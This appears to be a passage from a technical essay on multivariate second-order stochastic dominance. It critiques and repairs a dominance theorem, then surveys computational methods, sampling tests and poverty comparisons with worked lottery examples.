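Lottery E comes from C in the same way, with T equal to 2 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. With N goods, the condition on the scale becomes E[Tᴺ] = 1.

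The ranking of C over E also depends on where the scales start. Suppose we add ½ to every amount, perhaps to count savings the person already had, and enlarge the square to fit. C becomes a sure (1, 1), with product 1. E becomes (1½, 1½) with probability ¼ and (½, ½) otherwise, with average product ¾. The equality condition fails, so neither dominates the other. With a single risk, adding the same constant to both prospects never affects second-order dominance.

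Adding c to both goods changes the average product by c(E[X₁] + E[X₂]) + c². If two prospects have equal average products, they stay equal after this shift only if E[X₁] + E[X₂] is the same for both prospects. If we can shift each good's scale separately, the two prospects must have the same mean for each good.

### Two repairs

For prospects that always give a positive amount of every good, the definition does contain some information about the edges. Let Λ be a thin strip, the points with z₁ ≤ t and z₂ ≤ ε. The average area of Λ below X is

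E[min(X₁, t)·min(X₂, ε)].

If we divide this by ε and let ε shrink to zero, we get E[min(X₁, t)]. So if X dominates Y, E[min(X₁, t)] ≥ E[min(Y₁, t)] for every t, which is the general version of one-risk dominance for the first component. The same argument works for the second. Each component of X is therefore at least as good as the matching component of Y for everyone with an increasing concave utility, but it may have a higher mean.

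That leaves two ways to make the theorem true. One changes the definition and the other changes the class of utilities.

**Equal products for every group of goods.** With two goods, we require

E[X₁] = E[Y₁], E[X₂] = E[Y₂] and E[X₁X₂] = E[Y₁Y₂]

in addition to the lower-set inequalities. The proof then works on the edges as it does in the interior. The thin strips take the place of the lower sets, and equal means ensure that the constant part of u₁(s, 0) contributes the same to both prospects. Conversely, x₁ and −x₁ are both ortho-concave, so agreement among all ortho-concave utilities already implies equal means.

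**Non-negative mixed derivatives on the edges.** We keep the definition and exclude utilities for which u₁(x₁, 0) or u₂(0, x₂) is ever negative. A non-increasing function that is never negative is a mixture of indicators of intervals starting at 0, with no negative constant left over, so a higher mean can only help. The converse still holds because the area functions are zero along both edges and so stay in the class. With more goods, the condition applies to every group of goods except the one that contains them all.

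Every increasing utility meets the edge condition, so for continuous prospects Theorem 7 holds for people who like more of each good and have ortho-concave utilities. It fails only for some of the others.

Neither repair is enough for lotteries such as D, in which the amount of a good can be zero. For example, an even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 0) has the same means and the same average product as a sure (½, 0). S is zero inside the square for both, so the lower-set inequalities hold in both directions. But someone with the ortho-concave utility x₁ − ½x₁² prefers the sure bundle. So if outcomes on the edges are possible, we must also require one-risk dominance in each component. With more than two goods, the lower-set inequalities must also hold for every smaller group of goods.

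The version with equal products is easier to defend. It compares risk alone, as Rothschild and Stiglitz did, and a change of zero cannot undo it in the way it undid the ranking of C over E. If u is ortho-concave on the enlarged square, then adding constants to its arguments gives another ortho-concave utility, because

u₁(x₁, c) = u₁(x₁, 0) + ∫ u₁₂(x₁, t) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to c, and neither term on the right rises with x₁. Adding the same constants to both prospects therefore preserves dominance.

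The other repair allows the better prospect to have higher means, but only if its covariance is lower by exactly enough to keep the average product the same. C can dominate E because C's covariance is 0 and E's is 3/16. But a sure (0.6, 0.6) does not dominate a sure (½, ½), because their products are 0.36 and 0.25. A rule meant for people who like more of both goods should rank those two bundles.

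### Equal covariances

With equal products for every group, two prospects can be ranked only if they have the same means and the same covariance, since the covariance is E[X₁X₂] − E[X₁]E[X₂]. This excludes most pairs of test lotteries:

| Lottery | Mean of each good | Average product | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| B | ½ | 0 | −¼ |
| C | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| D | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| E | ¼ | ¼ | 3/16 |

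The repaired definition still ranks C above D, but it ranks no other pair among A, B, C and D. It therefore passes the first check, that C should rank above A, B and D, only for D.

The equality condition also limits which kinds of noise can count as harmful under the definition. Suppose Y = X + Z, where Z has mean zero given X. The covariance between the two goods is then larger by E[Z₁Z₂] under Y than under X, so X can dominate Y only if the noise in one good is uncorrelated with the noise in the other. If a recession threatens a person's income and health at the same time, the definition cannot rank the situation without this threat above the one with it.

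Even uncorrelated noise is not always enough for a ranking. Compare a sure (¾, ¾) with a gamble that pays

- (0, 0) with probability 1/16,
- (1, 1) with probability 3/16,
- (½, 1) or (1, ½) with probability 3/8 each.

The gamble has mean (¾, ¾) and average product 9/16, so its covariance is zero. Let Λ be the square without its upper-right quarter. The average area of Λ below the payoff is 32/64 for the sure bundle and 33/64 for the gamble, so the sure bundle does not dominate the gamble. When both goods are at least ½, this area equals ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼, so a person who has it as their utility is neutral to risk near (¾, ¾). At (0, 0) the area is 0, while the formula would give −¼. This person therefore suffers less from the worst outcome than a risk-neutral person would, and prefers the gamble.

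Noise in one good at a time avoids this problem because the area functions are concave in each good separately. The extra equalities also become more demanding as the number of goods grows. There are seven for three goods (three means, three expected products of two goods and one expected product of all three) and 1,023 for ten. The two lotteries for three goods that differed only in the joint distribution of all three are unranked, because E[X₁X₂X₃] is ¼ under one and 0 under the other.

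### Ortho-concave and concave utilities

When the definition does rank two prospects, some risk-averse people may disagree with it. Let

- X pay (1, ½) or (½, 1) with probability 3/8 each, and (½, 0) or (0, ½) with probability 1/8 each,
- Y pay (½, ½) with probability ½, (1, 1) with probability ¼, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) with probability 1/8 each.

Each good has the same distribution under X and Y, taking the value 0 with probability 1/8, ½ with probability ½ and 1 with probability 3/8. The average product is also the same, at 3/8. Nothing therefore fails at the edges, and all the equalities hold.

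We can check the lower sets by cutting the square into quarters. S is the same for both prospects in the lower-left quarter, higher for X by 1/8 in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and lower for X by 1/4 in the upper-right quarter. If we slide the upper-right part of a lower set Λ left by 1/2 or down by 1/2, it stays inside Λ and lands in the upper-left or lower-right quarter. So for every lower set Λ, X's total advantage in those two quarters is at least as large as its disadvantage in the upper-right one. The advantage and disadvantage are equal when Λ is the whole square. X therefore dominates Y, even under the repaired definition.

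Four utilities show who agrees:

| Utility | Ortho-concave | Concave | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(x₁x₂) | Yes | Yes | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| x₁x₂ | Yes | No | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | No | Yes | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| ln(1 + x₁ + x₂) | No | Yes | 0.789 | 0.795 |

The person with utility min(x₁, x₂) needs equal amounts of the goods, which Y is more likely to provide. This utility is not ortho-concave. Adding half a unit of both goods can raise utility by more than the sum of the gains from adding each alone. With x₁ = ½, this bonus rises from 0 to ½ as x₂ increases from 0 to ½, while ortho-concavity requires that it never rise.

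The logarithmic utility is harder to dismiss. If a person cares only about the total, with utility φ(x₁ + x₂), then u₁₂ is φ″, and ortho-concavity requires φ″ to be non-increasing. But φ″ increases with the total for the risk-averse utilities economists use most (logarithmic, power and exponential). The definition therefore leaves out nearly everyone who treats the two goods as perfectly interchangeable and has standard preferences over money.

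A person with utility x₁x₂ is indifferent between X and Y but prefers A to C, so the definition does not rank C above A even without the equalities. The increasing concave order and the repaired lower-set order each make rankings that the other does not. The concave order ranks C above A and B, and the lower-set order ranks X above Y.

### Dropping the equality

Dropping the equalities and keeping only the inequalities would let the definition rank many more pairs, but it would no longer be neutral about correlation. For a lower set Λ with area |Λ|, the average area below the payoff is ½|Λ| for A, ¼|Λ| for D and 0 for B. A therefore dominates D, and D dominates B, although the three differ only in how the goods are paired. C dominates D and B but not A. Atkinson and Bourguignon's second-order version for complements gives the same rankings.

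The preference for A extends beyond these lotteries. Each of Epstein and Tanny's moves towards stronger association raises S inside a rectangle and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so the average area cannot fall for any lower set. Without the equality condition, the utility −x₁x₂ is excluded and only utilities with u₁₂ ≥ 0 remain, which means that a person with any of the remaining utilities never prefers misfortunes to come separately.

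Using F instead of 1 − S would reverse this ranking. F is also non-decreasing in each argument, so majorization over lower sets applies to it too. The integral of F over Λ is the average area of the part of Λ that lies above the random point, and smaller is better. This average is ½|Λ| for A, ¼|Λ| for D and 0 for B, so B dominates D and D dominates A.

The choice still matters after we restore equal means and covariances. The test utilities for F are the negatives of these areas and have non-decreasing mixed derivatives, so they satisfy cross-prudence. Ortho-concave utilities have the opposite property. Someone who would rather face a health risk when wealth is intact has a reason to prefer F.

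### The claim that no definition existed

Bedard and colleagues state that no multivariate second-order definition existed. In a footnote, they cite chapter 17 of Haim Levy's textbook as support and report his observation that papers on multivariate risk focus only on first-order dominance.

Chapter 17 of Levy's *Stochastic Dominance: Investment Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016) is titled "Multivariate Utility Functions". The publisher's description mentions a new chapter, presumably this one, on rules for two attributes: a person's own wealth and their standing relative to a peer group. That is a narrower subject than multivariate risk in general. The focus on first-order rules also fits Levy's *The Investment Home Bias with Peer Effect*, which uses bivariate first-degree dominance to study whether comparing oneself with domestic investors can explain a preference for domestic assets.

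Levy's observation about where papers concentrate is weak evidence that no second-order definition exists, even if the footnote reports it accurately. The literature already contained several, including Russell and Seo's 1978 definition for increasing concave utilities and Atkinson and Bourguignon's 1982 second-order conditions for two attributes. Bedard and colleagues cite neither paper.

Later work used the term explicitly. *Stochastic programming with multivariate second order stochastic dominance constraints* (Meskarian, Fliege and Xu, 2014) studied optimisation problems in which a decision's random outcomes must satisfy such a dominance condition, with applications to portfolios. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance for Risk Averters and Risk Seekers* (Guo and Wong, 2016) covered both attitudes to risk. *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions*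 (Perez, 2018) developed statistical tests for first- and second-order dominance with two attributes.

According to the abstract of *Multivariate concave and convex stochastic dominance*, extensions to several attributes have received less attention than the one-risk theory and have used different classes of utilities, some of which require strong assumptions. The field had no agreed definition, and the 2023 proposal adds another candidate.

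Applying majorization over lower sets to 1 − S to compare risks seems to be new, as do the ortho-concave utilities that go with it. The resulting order differs from three earlier ones. X and Y above separate it from the increasing concave order. They also separate it from weighted-sum dominance with non-negative weights, because the worst total is ½ under X and 1 under Y. The lower set discussed earlier, which omits the upper-right quarter of the square, separates it from Atkinson and Bourguignon's order for complements.

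Bedard and colleagues' main results on principals and agents do not depend on Theorem 7, because no step in them compares expected utilities of random bundles. The false step therefore affects only the part of the paper about multivariate risk.

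## Checking dominance by computation and from samples

When the probabilities are known and there are finitely many outcomes, computation can determine whether one prospect dominates another under the chosen order. With samples, prospects that are truly ranked can look unranked, so the comparison also needs a statistical test.

### A linear programme for the increasing concave order

By the coupling theorem, X dominates Y in the increasing concave order if there is a table of joint probabilities under which the mean of Y, given X, is no higher than X in any good. A linear programme can search for such a table. It has one unknown for each pair of outcomes, one of X and one of Y, one equation for each outcome's total probability, and one inequality for each combination of an outcome of X and a good.

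For the triangle pair, where X takes values at the midpoints of the sides and Y at the corners and the centre, the programme has 12 unknowns, 7 equations and 6 inequalities. It is infeasible because the centre must receive probability ¼, but the probability at each midpoint can move only to the two corners of its side.

When there is no such table, the dual programme finds someone who disagrees with the ranking. Armbruster (2016), in *A Short Proof of Strassen's Theorem Using Convex Analysis*, writes it as a search for a utility. The unknowns are the utility of every outcome and the slopes of the utility at X's outcomes. The constraints make the utility increasing and concave, and the objective is to minimise E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)]. For the triangle pair, one feasible choice is the increasing utility that earlier ruled out dominance of X over Y:

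| Outcome of X | Utility | Slope in first good | Slope in second good |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5) | ½ | 2 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | ½ | 1 | 2 |

The difference in expected utility is then 1 − 1¼ = −¼. Multiplying the utility by a positive number multiplies the difference by the same number, so the minimum is 0 if X dominates Y and −∞ if it does not.

Armbruster also lets the user decide which changes count as improvements, by choosing a cone of directions in which utility must rise. Suppose everyone concerned would give up one unit of wealth for two of health. Adding this trade to the cone excludes utilities that would fall under it, so the order ranks more pairs of prospects. In the extreme case, where every change that raises one weighted sum counts as an improvement, the order reduces to one-risk dominance for that sum. If finitely many directions generate the cone,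 the search is still a linear programme.

### Optimisation with a benchmark

A planner often has to choose among many prospects, for example to find the cheapest budget whose uncertain results dominate those of the current one. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński introduced dominance constraints of this kind for one risk in 2003. In 2009 they extended them to vectors in *Optimization with multivariate stochastic dominance constraints*, using weighted-sum dominance with non-negative weights.

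Dominance of weighted sums became the usual choice because it reduces to one-risk comparisons. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2008), in *A Cutting Surface Method for Uncertain Linear Programs*, note that the increasing concave order requires checking a large class of utilities, and that no simpler test seemed available. For a given weighted sum, it is enough to compare average shortfalls below the benchmark's outcomes. They also let the planner restrict the weights to a polyhedron, for instance by giving one criterion between 30% and 50% of the total weight.

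That still leaves infinitely many weights, but Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra prove that a finite list, which depends only on the benchmark, is enough. Let lottery B be the benchmark, and let the weights be w and 1 − w. B's two sums are w and 1 − w, whose order reverses at w = ½. On each side of ½, B's average shortfall below each of its own outcomes is linear in w, while the shortfall of any other prospect below the same outcome is convex. If a convex function is no higher than a linear one at both ends of an interval, it is no higher in between. A prospect therefore dominates B if it passes the test at w = 0, ½ and 1.

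Lottery A passes at 0 and 1, where only one good counts, but fails at ½, where B's sum is always ½ and A's is either 0 or 1. For the benchmark Y from the triangle pair, the list has five weight vectors: (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1).

The list can grow exponentially, so their algorithm builds it as needed. It solves the problem with a few weight vectors, searches for weights at which the solution fails, adds them and solves again. With B as the benchmark and only the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the algorithm would accept A. The search would then find w = ½, where A's average shortfall below ½ exceeds B's by ¼, and adding this weight vector would rule A out.

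The process ends because the list is finite. The search takes the most computation, since it minimises a difference of two convex functions and can get stuck in a local minimum. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra use a branch-and-cut method to avoid this. *Two-Stage Optimization Problems with Multivariate Stochastic Order Constraints* (2016) proposes a combinatorial method for the same check and applies it to a supply chain.

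Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025) show in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* that, for a single risk, one need only compare the two shortfall curves at thresholds where they have the same slope. This could speed up the test for each weighted sum, but it does not reduce the number of weights to check.

### What the linear formulation changed

Armbruster and Luedtke avoided the search over weights by returning to the increasing concave order. In *Models and Formulations for Multivariate Dominance Constrained Stochastic Programs* (2010), they show that linear constraints can express second-order dominance under this order, whereas no efficient algorithm was known for the version based on weighted sums.

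Because the benchmark is fixed, the coupling condition multiplies the unknown joint probabilities by known benchmark outcomes. If the outcomes of the planner's prospect depend linearly on the decision, the condition is linear in the decision and the joint probabilities, and one linear programme can find both. With 100 scenarios, 100 benchmark outcomes and four criteria, the coupling adds 10,000 unknowns, 200 equations and 400 inequalities. Each further criterion adds 100 inequalities but no joint probabilities.

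The increasing concave order, which fits expected utility theory more closely, thus turned out to be easier to compute than weighted-sum dominance. It is also stricter: with A as the benchmark, B satisfies weighted-sum dominance but not the increasing concave order. In a minimization problem, the minimum objective value under Armbruster and Luedtke's constraint is therefore never lower than under the weighted-sum constraint. They apply their constraint to budget allocation with several objectives and to radiation treatment when organs move.

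*Risk Adjusted Budget Allocation Models with Application in Homeland Security* (2010) uses four criteria: property losses, fatalities, air departures and daily bridge traffic. Its two benchmarks are the government's current allocation and one that the RAND Corporation proposed. For some parameter values the government's recent allocations agreed with the model, and for others the model produced allocations that were cheaper and less risky than the benchmarks.

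Meskarian and colleagues replace the weighted-sum constraints with a penalty in the objective for violating them. Their method ran faster than Armbruster and Luedtke's linear programme on larger budget problems, but it enforces a weaker order, so the times are not directly comparable. In a portfolio problem with three market indices, their portfolio did better out of sample than both the benchmark and a mean-variance portfolio.

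Related orders appear in research on sequential decisions with several objectives. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) use the first-order lower-orthant order, plus strict dominance in at least one component, to remove policies that a decision maker need not consider. Their guarantee covers people with u₁₂ ≤ 0, but the patient in their motivating example, who values a treatment's efficacy times its comfort, has u₁₂ > 0. Their method would discard A in favor of a policy that yields (0, 1) or (1.1, 0) with even odds, because that policy dominates A by their criterion. Yet this patient gets an expected utility of ½ from A and 0 from the other policy. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) starts from the increasing concave order and relaxes it by checking only a chosen family of utilities.

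### Why samples need a different approach

Running the linear programme on a sample as if it were the true distribution gives unreliable answers. For example, an analyst may want to test whether the sure bundle C dominates D using only a sample from D. C dominates the sample exactly when neither good has a sample mean above ½. D's two coins are independent, so this happens in only about a quarter of large samples. In the rest, the programme is infeasible even though C dominates D, and collecting more data does not help.

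A test has to measure how far the sample is from dominance and compare this with what chance alone would produce. Perez does so for the integrated orders with two goods. For substitutes, the test uses J, the average product of the shortfalls below two thresholds. With samples of sizes m and n from X and Y, the statistic is

√(mn/(m + n)) · max [J_X(a₁, a₂) − J_Y(a₁, a₂)],

where J_X and J_Y come from the samples and the maximum is over all thresholds in the unit square. A large value is evidence against X dominating Y.

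With two goods, the statistic's distribution depends on the unknown distributions of X and Y, so no single table of critical values works for every case. Perez instead uses the bootstrap, which pools the two samples, repeatedly draws new pairs of samples from the pool and recalculates the statistic for each pair. If the original value is higher than 95% of the recalculated ones, the test rejects dominance at the 5% level.

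For example, suppose we test whether A dominates B using 100 draws from each. J is larger for A by about ½ at the thresholds (1, 1), so the statistic is about 3.5. The pooled sample looks like D, for which the 5% critical value is about 0.7, so the test clearly rejects dominance of A over B.

Anyone using the method should watch for three things:

- The order also requires one-risk dominance in each good, which Perez leaves to existing tests. Running all three tests at the 5% level can raise the chance of a false rejection to as much as 15%.
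- Failing to reject dominance does not establish it, since a small sample may reject nothing. Rejecting dominance of X over Y does not show that Y dominates X either, so each direction needs its own test.
- For complements, the test integrates 1 − S, but the formula Perez gives for calculating this integral is wrong. It uses the marginal distribution functions where their integrals belong. The correct expression is a₂I₁(a₁) + a₁I₂(a₂) − J(a₁, a₂).

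For any fixed number of goods, the sampling error in these integrals shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so Perez overstates the statistical problem in warning that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of goods. The amount of computation grows much faster, because every group of goods needs its own comparison (three for two goods, seven for three) and each added good multiplies the number of threshold combinations.

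### Measuring the distance from dominance

The largest advantage that any concave utility gives Y over X does not work as a test statistic for the plain concave order, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Statistical inference of convex order by Wasserstein projection*. Like the minimum in Armbruster's dual programme, this statistic has only two possible values, here 0 and infinity. Suppose X is always (0, 0) and Y is (−1, 0) or (1, 0) with equal probability. X dominates Y, so the statistic is 0. If we move Y's second outcome to (1, 1/n), dominance fails and the statistic jumps to infinity, however large n is.

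Kim and colleagues instead measure how far X is from the nearest prospect that dominates Y. They use the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. This distance changes only slightly when either distribution does. For the triangle pair, the distance is √3/8, or about 0.22. Moving X's outcomes inwards from (1.5, 1.5), (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0) to about (1.31, 1.31), (0.19, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.19) gives the nearest prospect that dominates Y, and lets the centre receive its share of probability.

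The calculation is a version of matrix majorization. When each prospect has n equally likely outcomes, it finds the doubly stochastic matrix P that brings the rows of PY as close as possible to those of X. P has n² entries regardless of the number of goods, and the objective is quadratic and convex.

The test can be used in finance. If traders cannot make riskless profits, the distribution of a suitably discounted asset price at a later date must be a mean-preserving spread of its distribution at an earlier date. The test suits this problem because it needs only the two separate distributions. Analysts can estimate these from option prices, but not how the prices at the two dates move together.

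The test requires equal means. If X gives more of every good than Y in every scenario, the distance is positive and a large enough sample should lead to rejection, even though X is better under every increasing concave utility. Kim and colleagues leave the version for increasing utilities to future work.

### Sampling error and dimension

When C is compared with a sample from D, the distance is that between (½, ½) and the sample mean. Its typical size for n draws is 1/√(2n), or 0.07 for 100 draws and 0.007 for 10,000. This case is easy because C is a sure bundle and only the sample mean matters.

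In general, Kim and colleagues bound the error by the expected distance between a sample of size n and the distribution it comes from. The bound shrinks like n^(−1/4) for up to three goods and like n^(−1/d) for d goods when d is at least five. Halving the bound requires 16 times as much data with two goods and 1,024 times as much with ten. If the outcomes are bounded and lie on a set of lower dimension, the rate can depend on that dimension rather than on the number of goods.

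The constants in the bound are also large. The test rejects dominance only if the measured distance exceeds a critical value of at least four times the bound. For two samples of 10,000 from the uniform distribution on the unit square, the critical value is at least 12.8. No two points in the square are more than 1.42 apart, so the test could never reject dominance. The critical value would not fall below 1.42 until each sample had about 68 million draws. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that most of their constants are loose. Their consistency theorem shows that, with enough data, the test detects violations that are large enough relative to the critical value, but the formula is not a practical guide for data of this kind.

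The distance gave sensible results in two of their experiments. In the first, X is uniform on the unit square and Y is X plus independent standard normal noise in each component, so X dominates Y. The measured distance tends to fall as the samples grow. In the second, X is a normal vector and Y is X plus noise and a shift of (1, 1). With 10,000 draws from each, the algorithm settles after about ten iterations at a squared distance close to 2, the squared length of the shift.

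To address critical values, Ruan (2026) proves in *Central limit theorem for Wasserstein projection* that the statistic's deviations from its expected value, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, approach a normal distribution. The result needs no extra conditions on the tails when only the safer prospect is sampled, but it generally does when the riskier prospect is sampled.

This result is more useful for putting a margin of error on a clear violation than for testing dominance. When C is compared with a sample from D, the squared distance averages 1/(2n), which still goes to zero when multiplied by √n. The limiting normal distribution therefore has no spread and gives no critical value. Ruan also centres the statistic on its expected value rather than on the true distance, so the result does not correct for the upward bias that sampling can cause.

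All these tests require the analyst to fix the sample size in advance. *Betting on Bets* (2026) develops tests that remain valid if the analyst checks the data as they arrive and stops at any time. It only sketches the extension to several attributes, using the indicators of upper sets. This extension would test full first-order dominance, which does not take risk aversion into account.

### Comparisons of poverty

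Most empirical work with two or more attributes concerns poverty and welfare. In this setting, F is the share of people who are poor in both attributes and 1 − S is the share who are poor in at least one, so the choice between F and S is a choice between these two measures of poverty.

*A review of stochastic dominance methods for poverty analysis* (2019) describes a set of comparisons by Duclos, Sahn and Younger. For Vietnam, they used household spending per person and children's nutritional status. Their test extends a one-attribute method by Davidson and Duclos and makes many comparisons on a grid of poverty lines. The results were:

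| Comparison | Number of attributes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rural and urban children in Vietnam | 2 | Rural children poorer |
| Colombia and the Dominican Republic | 2 | Some evidence of less child poverty in Colombia |
| Cameroon and Madagascar | 2 | No ranking |
| Ghana in 1993 and 1998 | 3 | No ranking |

They thus ranked two of the three pairs compared on two attributes, but not the pair compared on three. Four comparisons are too few to estimate how often dominance holds in general, but the third attribute does add conditions that a ranking must meet. Yalonetzky compared adults in Lima with those elsewhere in Peru on three attributes and also found no dominance. McCaig and Yatchew used bootstrap critical values to test the whole distribution of income and leisure, and found less poverty in Germany than in Britain or the United States.

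The review also states that if one population does at least as well as another by both F and S, every poverty measure that falls as either attribute rises must be no higher for the first population. The prospects V and W from the discussion of orthants are a counterexample. To show that no such measure is higher for the first population, an analyst has to test every lower set.

As of 2019, the review's authors knew of no application of second-order dominance to more than two attributes.
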